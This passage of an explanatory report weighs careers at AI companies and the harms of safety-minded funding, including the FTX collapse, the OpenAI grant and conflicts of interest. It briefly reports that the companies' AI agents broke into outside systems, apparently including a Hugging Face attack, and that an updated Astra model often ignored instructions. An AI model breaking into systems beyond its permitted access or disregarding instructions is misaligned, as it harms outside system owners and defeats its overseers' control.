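That is a small fraction, but few people work on safety either. If one more capabilities researcher speeds up progress by 1/6,000, the roughly 1,100 safety workers McAleese counted lose 1/6,000 of the time they have left. Each year of the researcher's work then means about 0.18 fewer years of safety work (1,100 ÷ 6,000). The loss is larger if fewer people drive progress. The last column of the table values a year of safety work at $1.6 million, the 2026 figure from the simple model of money and labour.

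| People who drive AI progress | Safety work lost per year of capabilities work | Yearly donation that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.18 years | $290,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.37 years | $590,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 years | $1.8 million |

This calculation is crude. Computing power also limits progress, so an extra researcher probably speeds it up by less than the table assumes, although an exceptional one could speed it up by more. 80,000 Hours also notes that slower progress now might lead to a more sudden jump later, because the supply of computing power would keep growing. Still, a capabilities researcher who hopes to offset the harm through donations may need to give a great deal. The same calculation is more favorable to safety researchers. If their work speeds up progress a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher's does, at most 0.11 years of safety work are lost for every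 year they contribute.

The fact that someone else would take a harmful job is little excuse for taking it, especially as the company presumably picked the candidate who would do it best. The same anonymous expert argued that a person could learn enough from capabilities work to do more for safety afterwards. 80,000 Hours does not rule out this argument, but is wary of it because people can use such reasoning to excuse unethical behaviour.

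#### Credibility without control

Safety staff can make a company look more careful than it is. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026. He later said in an interview that the company kept training and deploying models while publishing warnings about them (Infobae, *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias*, 2026). In an earlier response to an essay of his, OpenAI said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

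Robinson complains more about ordinary safety engineering than about extinction. He never knowingly met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to the essay that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If Robinson, who wrote the safety framework, could not get the company to work as he thought it should, a junior researcher is unlikely to succeed.

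OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which researched how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team reportedly never got it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

#### Shares and judgment

Nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Suppose one of them owns $3 million in shares and has to advise on whether to delay a new model. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost them $300,000. They might still give honest advice, but they would have a reason to find the arguments against a delay convincing. Pledging the shares to charity only partly removes the conflict, because a lower price would mean less money for causes they care about.

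Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Since he criticised both companies, money is a poor explanation for his warning. Zarkesh criticised Anthropic despite having worked there for almost two years, long enough to have vested shares. When everyone at a company owns shares, more people there have a financial reason to want it to go faster, even though equity does not decide what they believe.

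High pay can also keep people in jobs they think they should leave, a problem often called "golden handcuffs". Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also worried that colleagues' influence might lead employees to take the risks less seriously without having heard a good argument for doing so. The charity recommends keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. Before starting, it would also help to write down what would justify leaving.

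### Did insiders change what happened in 2026?

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes that Amodei signed it and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. President Trump has dismissed the need for any slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*.

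Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter. But the companies' agents had broken into outside systems, and both companies would have had good reason to stop and investigate even without the letter. The letter may have made the pauses longer or broader, but the break-ins look like the main cause. The pauses were also limited. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

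OpenAI cancelled the release of an updated Astra because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Someone inside the company had to discover these problems, so this is one of the better examples of internal testing keeping a flawed model from the public. It is less clear that people worried about catastrophe made the difference, since OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release a model that ignores instructions.

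Coxon's resignation had more effect on public opinion. His post received over 115 million views, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. That month Amodei proposed that the companies slow down together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both men had supported the idea before Coxon resigned, so he probably added pressure rather than changing their minds.

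Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He did not accuse the company of compromising safety, but left because he had concluded that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, even an excellent safety team at one company cannot solve the problem.

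Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, first tried to persuade the company from within. He got more than 250 employees to back a petition about Google's work for the Pentagon and sent the laboratory's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. He resigned in July because, he said, the deal Google signed had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding.

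Anthropic has made some costly changes. Zarkesh credits it with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Those decisions were probably easier because so many staff wanted a slowdown. But Amodei had argued for one himself, so it is hard to separate his employees' influence from his own views.

The clearest case of employees reversing a major decision weakened oversight. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty, employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board. A company can carry on without one researcher much more easily than it can without most of its staff. Employees who signed the 2026 letter also acted as a group, but they asked Washington for help, which put much less pressure on their employers.

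### What employees are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. It ended the practice after a public outcry. Later that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to give up any agreement that bans criticism over risk. Six of them remained anonymous, The Hill reported.

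California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report catastrophic dangers to managers or to state or federal officials. It does not clearly protect someone who posts on social media or talks to an outside evaluator.

On 11 September, the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, and Korbak was one of them. He says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

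OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of the three, Mikita Balesni, believes they lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, people considering a safety job should not assume they could share what they learn with outside investigators. The three also fear that communications about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

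### When each side is right

Surveys of experts do not settle the question. 80,000 Hours has run three, and the podcast 80k After Hours read out 11 anonymous answers on whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should consider jobs that also advance capabilities. The charity's article does not give the number who favoured each side, and the charity's own recommendation is "it's complicated". Some people think it is never acceptable to accelerate AI while nobody knows how to make it safe.

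The argument for joining is strongest when the job reduces risk whatever the company's leaders decide. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model reduces risk even at a careless company. The argument is also strong for research that needs unreleased models, especially if the company publishes the results so that its rivals can use them. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years has more reason to join, because the systems that matter most may never be available outside the companies.

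The argument against joining an AI company is strongest for capabilities jobs, and for safety jobs that only do good if the leadership listens. It is also stronger for people who could do similar work elsewhere, such as at METR, Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. All three study dangerous AI systems, and their staff can criticise a company without risking their own shares.

People who think rival companies would behave much worse, and that no agreement to slow down is possible, have a better case for helping the most careful company stay ahead. That case is weaker if an agreement is possible, because a company that insists on leading may be an obstacle to it. Employees should revisit the question whenever a rival makes a real concession. Zarkesh gives the example of OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded figures on how well its models learn from their training data, which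 could help companies agree on a common pace. He admits that a limit based on those figures might also suit OpenAI.

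## How can the money and the career advice do harm?

Donors who feared advanced AI helped pay for the early growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have brought the danger closer. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities and researchers who relied on its founder's fortune lost promised grants, and some had to repay money they had received. Other harms, such as critics keeping quiet to protect their funding, are harder to measure. Funders and charities have since adopted several safeguards, but there is little evidence on how well they work.

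### Early money for AI companies

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research the money would pay for. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

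Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI's main gain from its Open Philanthropy grant was the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

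Even a slight acceleration of AI could have cost more than the grant was worth. If a safety worker's time is worth $1.6 million a year, as assumed earlier, a field of 1,100 people loses about $4.8 million of preparation for each day that advanced AI arrives sooner. A little over six days would therefore cancel out $30 million of safety work. This calculation uses 2026 figures because the lost days would come just before advanced AI arrives, when the field is much larger than it was in 2017.

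The grant may not have had even that effect. OpenAI would very probably have survived without it, because its founding donors had already pledged $1 billion, though most of that never arrived. It might have run short of money sooner and turned to investors before 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In that case the grant slightly delayed the commercial race. But the $30 million could also have paid for an experiment that later impressed investors.

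It is just as hard to show that the board seat made OpenAI safer, because board discussions are mostly private. Karnofsky held the seat until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Two years after he left, the board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back, so even a majority of the seats gave less control than a donor might have hoped.

Donors also helped start Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three now fund AI safety on a large scale. FTX later invested $500 million.

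These investors probably made more difference than the OpenAI grant, because Anthropic was new. Its founders were well-known researchers who could have found ordinary investors, but perhaps later or on worse terms. Suppose the donors' money raised the chance that Anthropic would become a leading AI company from 60% to 80%. They would then be responsible for a fifth of whatever effect a leading Anthropic has. People will count the investment as a success if they think Anthropic's caution reduces risk by more than its competition adds, and as one of the worst mistakes safety-minded donors have made if they think the reverse.

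### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, mostly with Sam Bankman-Fried's money, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) gives a later total of over $190 million and reports that people had expected the fund to supply up to 40% of that year's longtermist grants from effective altruists.

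FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments. If the fund did supply 40% of longtermist grants, other donors would have had to give two-thirds more to replace that money. Instead, Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to raise its standard for new grants, so the collapse also hurt applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

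Korbinian Kettnaker, for example, had started a doctorate at Cambridge that October with a promise of $158,000 from the fund. The money had not arrived when FTX failed. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and he left the next day.

People who had already received their money worried that they would have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or earlier where fraud is involved. The table shows what happened to four organisations. It is based on statements by Effective Ventures and GiveWell and on reporting in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). Effective Ventures was then the legal parent of 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist projects.

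| Organisation | Money from FTX or its charities | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million received in 2022 | Repaid all of it |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million received through another charity | Repaid $625,000 |
| ProPublica, an investigative newsroom | $5 million promised for work on pandemics | Received the first part; the rest was on hold in November 2022 |
| Our World in Data, a statistics website | $7.5 million offered | Refused it after checking the donor |

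Many smaller recipients seem to have avoided being sued. Suing them would have cost too much to be worthwhile, according to the settlement papers as described in a discussion under a post by Habryka. But recipients could not have known this in early 2023. One American student told Howcroft about trying to give back more than $150,000.

Hundreds of people may have left other jobs for projects that depended on FTX, but there is no good count. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, but it judged applications by its usual standard and did not guarantee support. It also spent $753,162 on helping individuals through career changes, enough for about 38 people at $20,000 each. High Impact Professionals offered to match grantees with employers.

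Someone considering leaving a secure job for a grant should ask how much of the money they will receive before they resign. A year's salary already paid is safer than three years' salary promised by a fund that is eight months old.

#### Earning to give and reckless bets

Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because effective altruists had encouraged people to earn money and give it away. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Kahn reports that Moskovitz thought the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad. MacAskill answered that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and pointed to passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm for a greater good.

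A simple version of the advice can encourage reckless bets, although one person's crimes do not show that the advice produces fraud. A donor who values every dollar equally should accept a 51% chance of doubling a fortune and a 49% chance of losing it all. After ten such bets in a row, the average result is 22% more than the starting sum, but the donor has only about a 0.1% chance of having anything left. Bankman-Fried defended gambles of this kind in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen.

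The reasoning fails even by its own standard, because a cause's second billion dollars usually does less good than its first, so a donor should pay something to avoid losing everything. It also leaves out the customers whose money was at risk and the charities that had hired people because of the donor's promises.

### Whose questions get funded

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about human-made threats, has published an argument that large gifts steer biosecurity towards the wrong risks. A microbiologist who studies hospital infections may switch to engineered pandemics if most of the grants go there. If enough of her colleagues do the same, the donor's view of the danger will start to look like the field's consensus.

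Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants are large enough to have some of this effect, since BARDA and CEPI together spend only two to four times as much on the worst pandemics. The best reply to the charge is that the grants are small compared with what governments spend on public health in general. Donors can reasonably fund work on dangers that governments neglect, since nobody else will fund it.

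Whether these are the "wrong" risks depends on probabilities that experts dispute. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 300 times the superforecasters' estimate. Someone who trusts the superforecasters has good reason to complain that donors are drawing scientists away from outbreaks that are certain to happen. The complaint is weakest for measures like better masks and cleaner indoor air, which would help against both natural and engineered diseases.

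#### Pressure on critics

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the methods used to study existential risk. They said that some senior scholars had tried to stop them, largely for fear of offending funders. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which went through 28 versions, and Cremer and Kemp said the dispute had lost them friends, collaborators and mentors. Others thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the criticism.

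Cremer and Kemp did not claim that any funder had threatened them, and they did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified. MacAskill told them publicly that he was sorry and offered to help fund critical work. Still, people will censor themselves if they merely believe that criticism will hurt them, and a tolerant funder may never find out, because the criticism they abandon is never published.

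Open Philanthropy replied to similar complaints in 2024 by saying it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental matters, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. One reader answered that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could still hurt an applicant, and that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Open Philanthropy disputed that figure.

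A funder could test whether public criticism hurts a grantee's chances of renewal by comparing renewal rates for grantees who have publicly criticised it and similar grantees who have not. A list of critics it has funded is weaker evidence, because it leaves out anyone who never applied or never spoke up.

### Private money in public policy

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, helps pay for the Horizon fellowship, which places specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The objection is that voters did not choose Moskovitz and Tuna, yet their money influences who explains AI to legislators. People with equally strong views but no fortune cannot do the same. Even if each fellow gives honest advice, the funder decides which kinds of expert are available.

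Taxpayers also cover part of the cost of large gifts. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who give away shares can deduct their full market value and also avoid tax on the gain. Suppose a founder gives a charity shares worth $1 million that cost her almost nothing. At the top federal rates for 2026, the deduction can save her up to about $350,000, and she avoids about $238,000 in tax she would have owed on selling them. The public may give up more than half the value of the gift, with no say in how the charity uses it. Several members of Congress have complained about the lost revenue.

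Supporters reply that donors offset the influence of industry. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Without donor-funded specialists, many of the people who know enough to advise Congress on AI would work for the companies it wants to regulate. Open Philanthropy says its AI teams spend almost no time promoting particular policies, and that organisations it supports regularly propose rules that nearly all the leading AI companies oppose. It also says its grantees sometimes take opposite sides from one another.

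This is a good argument for having a counterweight to industry, but it doesn't entitle any one donor to provide it, and a legislator who hears from two wealthy groups still hasn't heard from the public. This is less of a problem when donors pay for expertise and elected officials make the decisions, especially if everyone knows who is paying. It gets worse if a few donors choose both the experts and the campaign groups that demand action on the experts' findings. More funders with different politics would help, as Drezner suggests.

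### Donors who hold AI shares

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or what they will fund. The transfer removes the motive of personal gain, but the couple still have an interest in a high share price, as do employees who pledge their shares to charity.

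Suppose a charity holds $10 billion in AI shares and considers a $1 million grant to a campaign for a pause in AI development. The grant would raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point, and a pause would halve the share price. The charity's expected loss on its shares is $50 million (1% × $5 billion), which is 50 times the grant. Even an unselfish trustee who wants to use the charity's wealth to fund vaccines has a reason to refuse the grant. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other assets would remove most of this conflict.

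The conflict may soon affect much more money. Before Anthropic went public, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the Anthropic founders' pledges at nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. Those pledges had roughly tripled in value by the time of the listing. Donors who made their money at Anthropic may sincerely believe that technical research inside AI companies is the best way to reduce risk. If they supply most of the field's funding, groups that want to stop AI development could struggle to raise money.

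Anthropic is also paying $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, including the damage its own products might do. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wants governments to do their own research instead of leaving it to AI companies. Anthropic has data that outsiders lack, so its research could still be valuable. It would be more convincing if independent researchers chose the questions and could publish without the company's approval.

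Conflicts of interest can come from friendship and family as well as money. When Open Philanthropy recommended the OpenAI grant, two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

The FTX Future Fund also supported groups close to its own people. It gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which listed both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers. The two grants made up about 18% of the $160 million the fund had awarded by September 2022. They may have been good grants. In a small field, the people who know most about a project are often friends of the people running it, and a funder that excluded them all would lose much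 of its expertise.

Advisers have interests too. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, point out that companies that run donor-advised funds usually earn fees on the money they hold, so they gain nothing when a donor gives it away. Allardice and Goldberg themselves lead GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which would benefit if donors gave faster.

### Dangerous information and weak projects

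An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. To help governments prepare, a biosecurity group might study how a virus could evade existing vaccines, then publish a paper that also helps an attacker. AI safety research can have a similar effect if it finds a better way to make models carry out long tasks.

Having many independent funders makes this problem worse, although it also protects good projects from one donor's mistakes. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of ten funders has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pay for it, compared with 10% if there were only one funder.

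Funders can reduce the danger by giving someone a veto over risky work. The FTX Future Fund let more than 100 people recommend grants from their own budgets, but its staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. That may be enough time to spot an obviously dangerous experiment, but probably not to judge a subtle one. Secrecy can also do harm, because a funder that hides its reasons for safety can hide poor judgment too. Cremer has urged effective altruists to treat less information as hazardous.

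Weak projects do harm when they use something scarcer than money. A mediocre research group might use a grant to hire a senior scientist who would have done 10 units of good a year at a better group. If she does only 4 at the mediocre one, the field loses 6 units a year, even though the group's annual report will show a gain of 4. A clumsy campaign can also make politicians less willing to meet better campaigners later.

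Career advisers can make the same mistake. Suppose an adviser persuades a pandemic planner who does 8 units of good a year to retrain for AI safety. Her replacement does 5 units a year, and in her new research job she does 2 more than the next candidate would have done. The adviser may count the move as a success, but it loses 3 units in pandemic planning and gains only 2 in AI safety, a net loss of one unit a year.

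### What safeguards have achieved

In the clearest success, Our World in Data's trustees turned down $7.5 million from FTX after making their own enquiries, so the organisation had no grant to repay. One refusal does not show that such checks reliably catch fraud, since many experienced investors had trusted FTX. But checking a donor costs little compared with returning $26.8 million.

After the collapse, Effective Ventures introduced stricter donor checks and commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the details, partly to protect people who spoke in confidence, so other charities can learn little about which warning signs people missed. It also decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities. A lawsuit against one should then be less likely to threaten the others,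 though each has to pay for its own administration.

Reserves have helped at least once, when GiveWell used its own unrestricted money to settle with the FTX estate and so protected the charities it had passed the grant on to. The size of reserve a charity needs depends on how much it relies on a single donor. If a donor who provides 80% of a charity's income leaves, a reserve of three months' spending would run out in less than four months, while a full year's spending would give the charity 15 months to find another donor.

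The head of an animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, but AI safety still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. If it stopped funding the field in 2026, the other funders would have to more than double their giving to replace it. Having several funders also offers little protection if they all hold Anthropic shares, because a fall in the share price would reduce all their budgets at once.

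Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's ties to OpenAI when it published the 2017 grant, but it did not say that Karnofsky, who took the board seat, had stepped aside from the decision. Disclosure let readers consider and criticise the conflict but did not remove it. Recusal goes further because the conflicted person takes no part in the decision. It is difficult in a field with 30 to 60 grantmakers, many of whom know one another, and a colleague who takes over the decision may still want to please the person who stepped aside.

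Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust selects members of the company's board. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they choose new trustees in consultation with it, so they are not fully independent. A stronger test of the trust would be a decision that executives opposed and that cost shareholders a great deal of money.
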